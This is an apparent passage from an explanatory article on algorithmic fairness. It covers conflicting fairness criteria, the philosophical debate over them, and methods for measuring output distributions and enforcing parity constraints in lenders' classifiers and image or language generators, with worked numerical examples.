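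The theorem applies no matter how the scores are produced, including by human judges. But because calibration is a property of scores and equalized odds can be a property of decisions, a lender can keep calibrated scores and still equalize error rates by using a different cutoff for each group. Precision will then differ between the groups.

### Whether the records are accurate

The theorems show which criteria conflict but not which to give up. That choice depends partly on whether the recorded difference between groups is real.

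*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the qualities a decision maker cares about, such as a student's ability, from the available measurements, such as test scores. Nobody can observe the qualities directly, so every decision maker has to assume something about how the measurements relate to them. The paper describes two such assumptions, which it calls worldviews.

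The first view, "what you see is what you get," is that the measurements are accurate. If so, a college can treat similar students similarly by making similar decisions for those with similar test scores. The second view, "we're all equal," is that the groups have essentially the same abilities, and that any recorded gap comes from biased measurement or from circumstances the decision should disregard. If so, giving each group the same distribution of decisions avoids discrimination. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admissions test, work differently for Black students, which would make the scores a doubtful measure of their ability.

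Each policy produces wrong decisions if the other worldview is true. If the groups really differ in ability, demographic parity leads a college to reject some students in favor of less able ones from another group. If they don't, a college that trusts the scores rejects some students because of measurement errors. Both worldviews may also be partly true, since biased measurement can exaggerate a real difference.

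Outside evidence can sometimes narrow the question. Arrests are an imperfect record of crime because heavier policing of minority neighborhoods can lead to more arrests for the same behavior. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) consider this less of a problem for violent crime, because the racial mix of people arrested is in line with what victims report.

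If the recorded outcomes are biased, equal opportunity, equalized odds and calibration all inherit the bias. A score can match arrest rates perfectly in both groups and still overstate how much crime one of them commits. Demographic parity doesn't rely on recorded outcomes, which is probably the strongest practical argument for it. Adjusting the records is not a reliable alternative. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites work by Sariola and colleagues on hiring data, in which equalizing the recorded base rates seemed to produce parity by the usual measures, but an absolute disparity of about 10% remained when they measured it with data from an audit study.

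### When a real difference is unjust

Even an accurate record may reflect injustice. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, distinguish measurement bias from "life's bias," the influences that turn people's potential at birth into unequal abilities later. In an example they borrow from Reuben Binns, women have a worse record of repaying loans than men. This is measurement bias if lenders let men pay late without recording it. But if women have more trouble repaying because they are more often single parents, the record is correct and the difference comes from life's bias, which may be unjust.

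This suggests a rule of requiring demographic parity if and only if the groups start with equal potential and either measurement bias or unjust life's bias has caused the later difference between them. People will apply the rule differently because theories of justice differ on which inequalities are unjust. Hertweck and colleagues argue that the rule fails even when everyone agrees on which inequalities are unjust, and they give a counterexample in each direction.

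In the first case, discrimination has left one group living near polluting factories, and without treatment, more of its children would be born with a severe disorder. A prenatal treatment prevents the disorder but causes recurrent migraines. Doctors have a perfectly accurate test for who needs it, so they treat more people from the polluted area. This violates demographic parity, and the disparity clearly results from injustice. Yet no patient has grounds for complaint, since everyone who needs the treatment gets it and nobody else gets the migraines. Moving closer to parity would harm some patients without helping anyone.

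The second counterexample is about rescue drones after a flood. One group lives mostly in a dense city and the other mostly in the suburbs, for reasons that involve no injustice. Sending the drones wherever they will save the most lives might make people in the city group ten times as likely to survive. Hertweck and colleagues argue that fairness still favors equal chances, because everyone has an equal claim to rescue. They would weigh this against the number of lives saved, and they concede that the example is less robust than the first.

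The first example is convincing, but it depends on the unusual fact that nobody gains from a mistaken decision. With loans, an applicant who is likely to default may still want the money, and one who would have repaid clearly loses if refused. So the example disproves the general rule but doesn't show that parity is wrong for lending. Hertweck and colleagues similarly argue that judging a gap requires considering how the decisions distribute benefits and harms, as well as what caused the gap.

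### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) considers 11 of these criteria in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* and argues that none is necessary for fair prediction, except perhaps calibration within groups.

The argument uses coins. Each person receives a coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The algorithm uses the label as the score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. No method could do better, and the room plays no part in the prediction. Suppose that the coins land exactly in line with their labels:

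| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labeled 75%, 8 labeled 12.5% | 10 labeled 60%, 10 labeled 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predictions of heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm violates demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and equal precision, even though the base rates are equal. Hedden considers it obviously fair to the people in both rooms and concludes that fairness can't require any of these criteria. If he is right, the impossibility theorems don't show that unfair prediction is unavoidable, because fairness requires at most one of the conflicting conditions.

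The error rates differ because most coins in Room A are easy to call, while those in Room B have a close to 50% chance of landing heads. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) discusses this effect as "infra-marginality." Error rates depend on how far people are from the cutoff, so they can differ between groups even when everyone faces the same cutoff.

In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarizes one of several replies. This reply, written with three colleagues, holds that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. The cases do differ, since the label on a coin describes that coin, whereas a defendant's risk score is based on how other people with similar records behaved. Hedden admits that the example is unrealistic and that race, unlike a room number, affects people's lives and records, but one fair case that violates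 a criterion is enough to show that the criterion isn't necessary for fairness.

Other replies focus on what people do with predictions. Raghavan reports the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's objection that calibration is about what to believe, while fairness is about how we act. Hellman prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups, because a difference in this ratio suggests that the decision maker weighs the two kinds of mistake differently for each group. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari argue that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit and harm. If willingness and ability to repay are what justify a loan, this principle comes close to equal opportunity.

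Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates can lead to unequal sentences. Suppose a court gives the maximum sentence to everyone rated high risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences is the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If those rates are 20% and 5% and the sentences are a year apart, people in the first group who would not reoffend serve 1.8 months more on average.

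Hedden can accept most of this, because the argument is about predictions. Hedden grants that a fair prediction can lead to an unjust decision, that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness, and that it is sometimes right to alter a fair algorithm to avoid bad consequences. These concessions matter a great deal to anyone choosing a target distribution, because approvals and detentions are decisions. The coin example shows that unequal error rates don't prove an algorithm unfair, but it doesn't show that a lender or a court may ignore them.

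### The case for a single threshold

Detaining a defendant before trial may prevent a violent crime, but it also does harm, c, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues measure in crimes prevented. If a defendant's chance of committing a violent crime is r, detention is worthwhile when r is greater than c, so the best rule applies one cutoff to everybody. They prove that a court that also wants equal detention rates, or equal false positive rates, across groups does best with a separate cutoff for each group. In practice, these cutoffs will almost always differ.

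To estimate the cost, they trained their own risk model on 3,377 defendants from Broward County and compared rules that each detain 30% of them. The single cutoff detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Each of the other rules met one of the requirements below, at the cost shown:

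| Requirement | Detainees whom the single cutoff would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The moral argument for the single cutoff is that it holds everyone to the same standard. With separate cutoffs, a court may release one defendant and detain another of a different race who is no more dangerous. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that equalizing error rates can hurt members of every group, because it often requires treating some low-risk people as high risk and some high-risk people as low risk.

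The argument depends on good risk estimates, which calibration doesn't guarantee. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In both races 20% of defendants would reoffend, and the official detains anyone with a risk above 30%. The official uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores arrests for white defendants and gives them all 20%. The scores are calibrated and the cutoff is the same for everyone, but only Black defendants are detained. An auditor who saw just the scores and outcomes could not tell that the official had ignored white defendants' arrests, so Corbett-Davies and colleagues recommend inspecting the algorithm itself.

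The simple calculation also treats every detention as equally harmful, although jailing the sole carer of young children does more harm than jailing someone without dependents. It leaves out long-run effects as well. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth over time, and that a university may reasonably care about the mix of students it admits as well as about each applicant.

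Which error matters most also depends on the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, since the main danger is missing someone. It favors equal false positive rates for detention, because a false positive jails someone who would not have offended. It favors calibration for a clinical score that a doctor compares with a single cutoff.

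A court can also reduce the harm its errors do to defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that better data would lower error rates, that a higher cutoff would mean fewer wrongful detentions in every group, and that high-risk defendants could be supervised in the community instead of jailed. Raghavan adds that when a high-risk rating leads to support rather than punishment, the theorems still apply, but people may object less to unequal error rates.

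## Measuring how far outputs are from the target

Whether the target is equal approval rates for two groups of applicants or an even split of men and women among generated chief executives, the procedure for checking a system against it is the same:

1. Fix the prompts or cases.
2. Collect outputs under the settings that real users get.
3. Assign each output to a category.
4. Count the categories and turn the counts into shares.
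5. Compare the shares with the target.
6. Report how uncertain the comparison is.

Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) did this for race in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*. They wrote 150 prompts, each naming a job, a US place or a surname, and asked three image generators for 100 pictures per prompt. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort the faces into White, Black, Asian, Hispanic and other, then compared the shares with census figures. They treat the census as a reference distribution and leave open whether pictures should match it.

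The results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Mucher and colleagues picked the jobs, places and surnames in which each racial group is most heavily represented, so their averages describe that list and not everyday requests. Small changes in wording can also shift the results. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) had people label about 2,000 faces from Stable Diffusion. The share of women was 23% when the prompt asked for the face of "one person" and 55% when it asked for "a person".

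Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) argue in *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* that every claim of fairness should prompt the question "Fair under what examples, and collected by whom?" For example, a risk score that passes a fairness test on defendants from one county may fail the same test on defendants from another state. They suggest that activists, journalists and other interested parties each assemble their own test cases and keep some hidden so that developers can't train a system to pass them.

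### Three divergences

In the formulas below, q_i is the share of outputs in category i and p_i is the target share. The example is an image generator whose outputs show 80% men and 20% women, with a target of 50/50.

Total variation is half the sum of the gaps:

TV(q, p) = ½ Σ |q_i − p_i| = ½ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.30

This has a simple meaning, which is that 30 of every 100 pictures would have to change category to meet the target.

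Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q_i ln(q_i / p_i) = 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.19 nats

KL divergence, measured here in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), is how fast evidence of a mismatch builds up. At 0.19 nats, each new picture typically multiplies the odds that the split is 80/20 rather than 50/50 by about 1.2.

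Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint m, which is 65/35 in this case:

JS(q, p) = ½ KL(q‖m) + ½ KL(p‖m) = 0.07

The 0.07 uses base-2 logarithms, which make the scale run from 0 to 1.

The three measures can rank the same problems very differently:

| Target | Outputs | TV | KL(q‖p), nats | KL(p‖q), nats | JS, base 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 80/20 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
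| 50/50 | 55/45 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 99/1 | 100/0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | infinite | 0.005 |

Total variation is misleading when a small group disappears. In the last row, a whole group is missing, yet the score is only a fifth of the score for a mild 55/45 imbalance.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and reports often don't make clear which order they use. With the target first, it is infinite whenever the outputs lack a group that the target includes. This can happen even when the generator matches the target exactly, because small samples often miss small groups. With the outputs first, missing a small group increases the divergence only slightly.

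JS divergence is always finite and doesn't depend on which distribution comes first, but its values are easy to misread. A 30-point gap scores just 0.07, and a 5-point gap scores about one-fortieth of that. The score also depends on the base of the logarithm, and some researchers report its square root, called the JS distance. The 80/20 generator could therefore score 0.05, 0.07, 0.23 or 0.27. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) uses three of these four versions in different tables and warns readers not to compare divergences with distances.

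All three measures ignore the order of categories. If a fifth of the people in a set of pictures are in the wrong age group, the score is the same whether they are ten years too old or fifty. Wasserstein distance multiplies each misplaced share by how far it has to move, so it gives 2 years in the first case and 10 in the second. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie et al., 2026), a test of how well AI models predict human behavior, uses it for ordered categories. A set that is 80% men gets the same score against an even split as one that is 80% women, so an auditor should publish the shares as well as the divergence.

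### How many outputs are enough

If outputs are independent, the usual 95% margin of error for a share p measured on n outputs is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a rate near 50%, 30 outputs give a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, 100 give about 10, and about 385 give 5. Comparing two groups requires a larger sample. A lender needs about 770 applicants from each group to estimate the difference between their approval rates to within 5 points.

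Small samples can't reliably show whether a generator meets a tight tolerance. An exactly balanced generator would miss a five-point tolerance in 58% of tests that used 30 outputs. With 100 images for each combination of job and model, *Newer Is Not Fairer* treats 16 of its 80 results as too close to 50% to be definitive. Even that is a little optimistic, because each set of 100 came from five prompt wordings with 20 images each, and five other wordings might have given a different share.

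Sampling noise also raises measured divergences, because they can't fall below zero. With 30 outputs, an exactly balanced generator has an average total variation of 0.07 from its target. More categories increase this error. Evaluators therefore need to compare a score with what a perfect system would get from a sample of the same size.

### Errors in the attribute classifier

More outputs don't help if the attribute classifier mislabels them. Suppose it recognizes 90% of women as women (its sensitivity) and 95% of men as men (its specificity). The share it reports combines women it got right and men it got wrong:

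observed = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives

p = (observed − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the classifier labels 50% of the people as women, the true share is (0.50 − 0.05)/0.85, or about 53%. The correction also divides the margin of error by 0.85, so a margin of 5 points becomes almost 6.

The classifier that is off by three points here is far too inaccurate to measure a small group. If 1% of the people belong to the group, it will place nearly 6% in it, most of them wrongly.

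Teo and colleagues tested this correction on hand-labeled faces. In one set, 64.2% were women. A classifier that was about 97% accurate gave an estimate of 61%, which the correction raised to 63.8%. A weaker classifier gave 53.2%, which the correction raised to 63.6%. Several published methods for making generators fairer had reported improvements smaller than the best classifier's error in these tests, so it is hard to know whether the methods worked.

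The correction depends on accurate error rates. Teo and colleagues measured error rates on real photographs and found that they carried over well to generated faces. *Newer Is Not Fairer* relied on one reviewer, who agreed with the classifier on 48 of 50 images, which is compatible with an error rate from about 1% to 13%. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) checked its classifier on 1,832 faces from prompts such as "a group of three Black women" and treated the demographics requested in the prompt as the correct labels. But a generator may draw unusually clear examples of a group named in the prompt, so the classifier could do worse on faces from neutral prompts.

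Some outputs don't fit any category. *BiasIG* (2026) discards images that its classifier repeatedly fails to label, while Zheng and colleagues report the unlabeled share separately. Reporting it is safer. If a classifier finds 40 men, 40 women and 20 unclear faces, discarding the unclear faces makes the share of women 50%, when the true share could be anything from 40% to 60%.

A large measured gap can still be real despite these problems, because a classifier that mislabels 10% of outputs can change total variation by at most 0.10. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports total variation for race between 0.23 and 0.81, depending on the image model, and argues that ordinary classifier error is unlikely to explain these gaps. The argument is convincing for values near 0.81 but less so for values near 0.23.

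### Categories that appearance does not show

Correcting for errors assumes that a right answer exists. An invented person has no self-declared race or gender, so a classifier can at best match how people perceive the picture, and people disagree. Mucher and colleagues had two members of their team label 300 faces. The two scored 0.79 for agreement with each other and an average of 0.72 with Gemini, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. For the Hispanic category, agreement among all three was 0.46. Gemini labeled many faces as Hispanic that the two people saw as White.

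In the US census, people report for themselves whether they are Hispanic, and Hispanic people can be of any race. A count of faces that look Hispanic to someone measures appearance instead, so the gap between the two figures is partly a difference in definitions, which a better classifier wouldn't fix.

Gender raises a milder version of the problem. The classifier in *Newer Is Not Fairer* must label every face as a man or a woman, so its counts have no category for anyone else. Religion and sexual orientation are even harder to measure, because a picture can show them only through signs such as clothing or jewelry. Requiring a generator to meet a quota of such signs would push it toward caricatures. For attributes like these, an auditor can count what a text states explicitly, or decline to measure them in pictures.

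Mucher and colleagues also measured skin tone, which doesn't require deciding what race someone is. Among faces that Gemini labeled Black, average skin lightness on a scale of 0 to 100 was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, 48.0 for Flux Schnell and 50.1 for Imagen 4 Fast. Two of these generators could therefore show the same share of Black people but with very different skin tones. Lighting and shadows introduce error into skin tone measurements.

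### Faults that a matched total can hide

A system can match its target on every attribute that an auditor checks and still treat some people very differently. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an example in which the four combinations of race and gender are equally common. As a lending rule, it would approve Black men and white women and nobody else:

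| Approval rate | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White applicants | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All applicants | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The rule passes separate tests for race and gender despite gaps between combinations of the two. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, which can be unintentional. They found similar gaps after applying standard machine learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes 2019 experiments in which common fairness methods often equalized results for single attributes but left substantial gaps for combinations.

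Checking every combination of attributes quickly becomes impractical, since 18 yes-or-no attributes make 262,144 combinations. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a violation among so many subgroups is as hard as a well-known learning problem that has no efficient solution in the worst case. Their proof also suggests that, in practice, an ordinary learning algorithm can be trained to search for the group that the system treats most differently. This worked on a data set with 18 protected attributes. The search still needs limits on what counts as a group, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group made up of everyone it got wrong.

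Opposite skews can also cancel across prompts, as they did in Imagen's pictures of hospital leaders. *Newer Is Not Fairer* tested Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on ten jobs that women have historically dominated. At least 80% of the cleaners it generated were men, but seven of the ten jobs had a majority of women, so the overall share of men was a fairly balanced 45%. An auditor can avoid this cancellation by computing the divergence for each prompt before averaging. Per-prompt results are noisier, though. With 20 images per prompt, an exactly balanced generator would miss an even split by about 9 percentage points on average.

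The third fault is in the content. Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026), in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, prove that a generator can have exactly the right group shares, and be close to the real data overall, while imitating one group much worse than the others. They propose a requirement on quality. Let P_a be the distribution of real examples from group a, and Q_a the distribution of generated ones. For every pair of groups a and b,

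|D(P_a‖Q_a) − D(P_b‖Q_b)| ≤ δ

where δ is the tolerance and D can be any of a family of divergences that includes the three above. These divergences compare whole images or texts, so researchers have to estimate them. Vérine and colleagues used two scores, precision and recall, which mean something different here than they do for a lending model. Precision is the share of generated items that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of the real range that the generator covers. Roughly, they measure realism and variety.

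Even after surplus outputs from several generators were discarded to get the right shares of men and women, the quality of the outputs differed between the two groups. For pictures of faces, the gaps were as large as 3.2 points in realism and 7.7 in variety. For short biographies written by language models, they reached 25 and 15 points. In most cases, outputs about women were more realistic and outputs about men were more varied. Across all the experiments, how closely a model matched the target shares was almost unrelated to the size of its quality gaps.

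To reduce the gaps, Vérine and colleagues retrained the models to improve whichever group was currently doing worst. In one face generator, the gap in realism fell from 2.0 points to 0.1 and the gap in variety from 4.2 to 0.2. The gaps for biographies shrank much less, with one model's realism gap falling from 25.4 points to 22.3. Retraining also lowered variety for the face generator's better-served group, from 91.7% to 86.6%. Their theory predicts something like this, since a model that must treat all groups about equally can't do much better overall than it does on the hardest group.

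A generator that was equally bad for everyone would also meet the requirement, so a minimum standard of quality is needed too. Because the requirement judges quality against real examples, a generator can also score well by copying stereotypes in them, such as women mostly smiling and men not. Stereotyped content therefore needs a separate check. Mucher and colleagues, for example, measured how similar the faces within each group were. In all three generators, faces labeled Black resembled one another more than faces in other groups did.

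### Reading a language model's distribution

An auditor can find a language model's output distribution in three ways. The first is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. The second is to use the probabilities the model computes for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), which can give the shares for a multiple-choice question in one step. The third is to ask the model to state the percentages itself.

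Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared the three methods in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They asked models to reproduce how groups such as Democrats or women had answered survey questions, and measured the total variation distance between the models' answer distributions and the real ones. For the sampling method, the model wrote 30 answers in a single reply.

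| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers in a row | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Token probabilities did worse than giving every option an equal share, which would score 0.363. They tended to concentrate on one or two options. Part of the error in the middle column is sampling noise, because even 30 random draws from the target distribution would score 0.115. In a simpler test, the models were given the exact bias of a coin, and their token probabilities were still badly wrong.

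A later paper, *SimBench* (2025), also found stated percentages more accurate than token probabilities for every model it tested that had been trained to follow instructions. Token probabilities are often impractical as well. Huang, Diggans and colleagues calculate that using them to read a distribution over 300 airports would take 300 to 900 passes through the model. Most providers return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, and one commercial model in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) returns none.

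Auditors who want to know what users will receive should sample a model's answers repeatedly rather than ask it for percentages, because the repeated answers are the output distribution itself. Meister and colleagues scored each method by its closeness to human opinion, which is the right test for predicting a survey but not for this kind of audit. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) warns that models can describe probabilities that they don't follow. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), more than 94% of calls gave the same option when all options should have been equally likely. The problem persists in newer models. *BehaviorBench* tested 20, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and found that general-purpose models tend to understate how much people differ.

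Huang, Diggans and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B where a traveler leaving Indianapolis would fly. When the model wrote out percentages, it spread them over about 35 airports, but when they asked 300 separate times for one destination, it named Chicago O'Hare every time. With a setting that allowed more randomness, 97% of the answers were O'Hare and 3% were Midway, which is also in Chicago.

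## Enforcing a constraint on a classifier

A lender whose approval rates miss the target can fix them in two main ways. It can keep its model and change the cutoff scores, or it can train a new model that takes the target into account.

### A separate cutoff for each group

Suppose a lender has enough money for 60 loans and 100 applicants from each of two groups. Its model gives every applicant an accurate score, the chance that the person would repay:

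| Score | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 50 |

The best 60 applicants are those who score 0.8, 40 from group A and 20 from group B, and the lender can expect 48 of them to repay. To satisfy demographic parity, the lender instead makes 30 loans in each group. In A it lends to 30 of the 40 people who score 0.8. In B it lends to all 20 people who score 0.8 and to 10 of the 30 who score 0.6. It now expects 24 repayments from A and 22 from B, or 46 in total. Parity lowers the expected number of repayments by two because ten borrowers who score 0.6 replace ten who score 0.8.

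This method, threshold post-processing, always takes the highest scorers within each group, so no other way of making 30 loans to each group would yield more expected repayments. Allowing a tolerance reduces the loss in expected repayments. If approval rates may differ by ten points, the lender makes 35 loans in A and 25 in B and expects 47 repayments. Equal opportunity happens to give nearly the same split as parity here, with about 31 loans in A and 29 in B, which reach about 44% of the people in each group who would repay.

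The lender needs a lottery to choose 30 of the 40 people in A who share a score. With finely graded scores, ties are rare, and one fixed cutoff per group is enough for demographic parity or equal opportunity. Equalized odds is harder because both the true positive rate and the false positive rate must match. Moving a group's cutoff traces a curve of possible pairs of rates, and if the model predicts better for one group, the two curves may not meet at a useful point. Hardt and colleagues solve this by giving a group two cutoffs. The lender approves everyone above the higher one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and approves people in between at random with a set probability. The randomness makes decisions less accurate for the better-predicted group, so that its error rates match those of the group the model predicts worst.

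To see what each criterion would cost, they used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups. They imagined a lender that breaks even on a group of borrowers when 82% of them avoid default, and compared its profit with the most it could make using any cutoffs it liked:

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
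| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The order is more informative than the amounts. "Default" here meant falling 90 days behind on any account, which is much more common than defaulting on a particular new loan.

Cutoffs can't make up for poor scores, but Hardt and colleagues prove that they waste little of what good scores offer. For equalized odds or equal opportunity, with losses between 0 and 1,

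expected loss ≤ lowest possible loss under the same criterion + 2√2 × d

where d measures how far the scores are from ideal ones. It is the largest difference, over all cutoffs, groups and outcomes, between the shares of people whom the two sets of scores put above the cutoff.

### Putting a price on violations

Constrained training builds the limit into the search for a model. The lender wants the classifier h with the fewest errors whose gap between groups is no larger than a tolerance c. The usual way to solve such a problem is to combine the two aims in one formula, the Lagrangian:

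L(h, λ) = error(h) + λ × (gap(h) − c), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ sets how heavily the training objective penalizes the gap. If λ is too low, the classifier that minimizes the objective still has a gap above the limit. If λ is too high, the classifier loses more accuracy than the limit requires.

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) finds the Lagrange multipliers by setting up a game between two algorithms. A learner chooses a classifier to make L small, while the other algorithm sets a multiplier for each constraint to make L large.

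1. The second player starts with equal prices on all the constraints.
2. The learner trains the best classifier it can at those prices. Each price acts as a surcharge or a discount on approvals in a group, so any standard training program that accepts different costs for different mistakes can do this step.
3. The second player checks the new classifier, raises the price of every constraint that it violates and lowers the others.
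4. The two repeat these steps until neither could gain more than a small amount by changing its average choice. The result is the average of all the classifiers trained along the way.

Suppose the lender in the first example now has unlimited money and approves any of the 200 applicants who is more likely than not to repay. It approves 60 people in A and 50 in B, a gap of ten points, and wants no gap at all. The second player adds t to the loss for each approval in A and subtracts t from the loss for each approval in B. For someone in A with score s, the expected loss is now (1 − s) + t for approval and s for refusal, so the learner approves people who score above (1 + t)/2. In B the cutoff is (1 − t)/2. If the learner has access to the group label, these adjustments have the same effect as setting a separate cutoff for each group.

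As long as t is below 0.2, the learner's decisions don't change. Just above 0.2, the cutoff in A passes 0.6, and all 20 people with that score lose their loans. Approvals in A drop to 40, leaving its approval rate ten points below B's. The second player then lowers t, and the 20 people get their loans back. No value of t makes the learner settle on a single classifier with equal approval rates, but the lender can equalize the rates by picking one of the two classifiers at random, with equal probability, for each applicant. The approval rate is then 50% in both groups, and the expected number of errors rises from 59 to 61.

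This is why the method may return a randomized classifier. Two people in A with identical applications and scores of 0.6 can get different answers by chance, which a lender may find hard to defend. Agarwal and colleagues therefore offer an alternative that tries a grid of penalty weights and keeps the single classifier with the best balance of errors and gap. This is practical for two groups, but with four the grid has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, and they think both require too much computation.

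The method can enforce demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, but not calibration or equal precision. The last two are measured over the people the classifier picks out, so the set of people to average over changes with the classifier.

In tests on four data sets, the method generally matched or beat group cutoffs and two ways of adjusting the training data. Group cutoffs brought the gap to roughly zero but sometimes made more errors. Agarwal and colleagues point out that their method, unlike cutoffs, can make decisions without data on an applicant's group.

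### A stand-in for the approval rate

The reductions method trains many classifiers, whereas Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Constraints*, wanted a constraint that fits into a single training run. The approval rate is hard to use for this because it changes only when someone crosses the line between approval and refusal. Most small adjustments to a model move nobody across that line, so the rate usually doesn't indicate which way to adjust the model.

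Zafar and colleagues replace the approval rate with a quantity that changes smoothly. Let z be 1 for members of one group and 0 for the other, let z̄ be its average, and let d(x) be an applicant's distance from the line, positive on the approval side. They limit the covariance of the two:

−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ) ≤ c

The covariance is zero when the two groups have the same average distance from the line. For demographic parity and simple models such as logistic regression, the problem is convex, so a standard algorithm can reliably find the best solution. Versions that constrain error rates do not have that guarantee.

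Equal average distances don't ensure equal approval rates, though. Suppose nine of every ten people in group A are 1 unit from the boundary on the approval side and the tenth is 9 units from it on the other side, while the reverse is true of group B. Both averages are zero, so the covariance is too, but the lender approves 90% of A and 10% of B. Real data are rarely so lopsided, but a lender that uses this constraint still has to measure the actual approval rates afterwards.

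Enforcing the constraint can also greatly reduce accuracy. In one set of synthetic data, the unconstrained model was 87% accurate and approved 33% of one group and 74% of the other. Tightening the constraint brought the rates to 50% and 51% and accuracy down to 74%. In a second set, where group and outcome were more closely related, making the rates nearly equal cut accuracy from 87% to 60%, when a coin toss would score 50%. For organizations that can't accept such losses, Zafar and colleagues offer a version in which the user sets how much worse the model's predictions may become, and the algorithm minimizes the covariance within that limit.

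### Entering the target rate directly

A covariance limit of 0.01 is hard for a lender or regulator to interpret. Demographic parity also doesn't determine the approval rate, since approving 10% of each group satisfies it as well as approving 60% does. *Tuning Fairness by Balancing Target Labels* (Kehrenberg, Chen and Quadrianto, 2020) lets the user set the target approval rate directly.

One approach treats the recorded decisions as an unreliable version of the decisions that someone should have made. Suppose an employer has hired 50% of applicants from group A and 20% from group B, and wants a model that would hire 40% of each. Of every 100 applicants in B, the 20 hired keep their "yes", and 20 of the 80 rejected should also have received one. Of every 100 in A, 10 of the 50 hired should have received a "no".

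Nobody has to decide which 20 or which 10. The model learns to predict q, the chance that an applicant deserves a "yes" under the target, and a formula converts q into the chance that the old records contain one:

- in group A: q + (1 − q)/6, because 10 of the 60 people who should get a "no" have a "yes" on record
- in group B: 0.5 × q, because only 20 of the 40 people who should get a "yes" have one on record

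Training then fits these converted chances to the records. A model that favors an applicant from B whom the employer rejected is penalized only slightly, so it can raise B's rate by choosing the rejected applicants who most resemble successful ones. The formulas use the group label only during training. Kehrenberg and colleagues also show that if the two groups are the same size, any model that hires 40% of each must disagree with at least 15% of past decisions.

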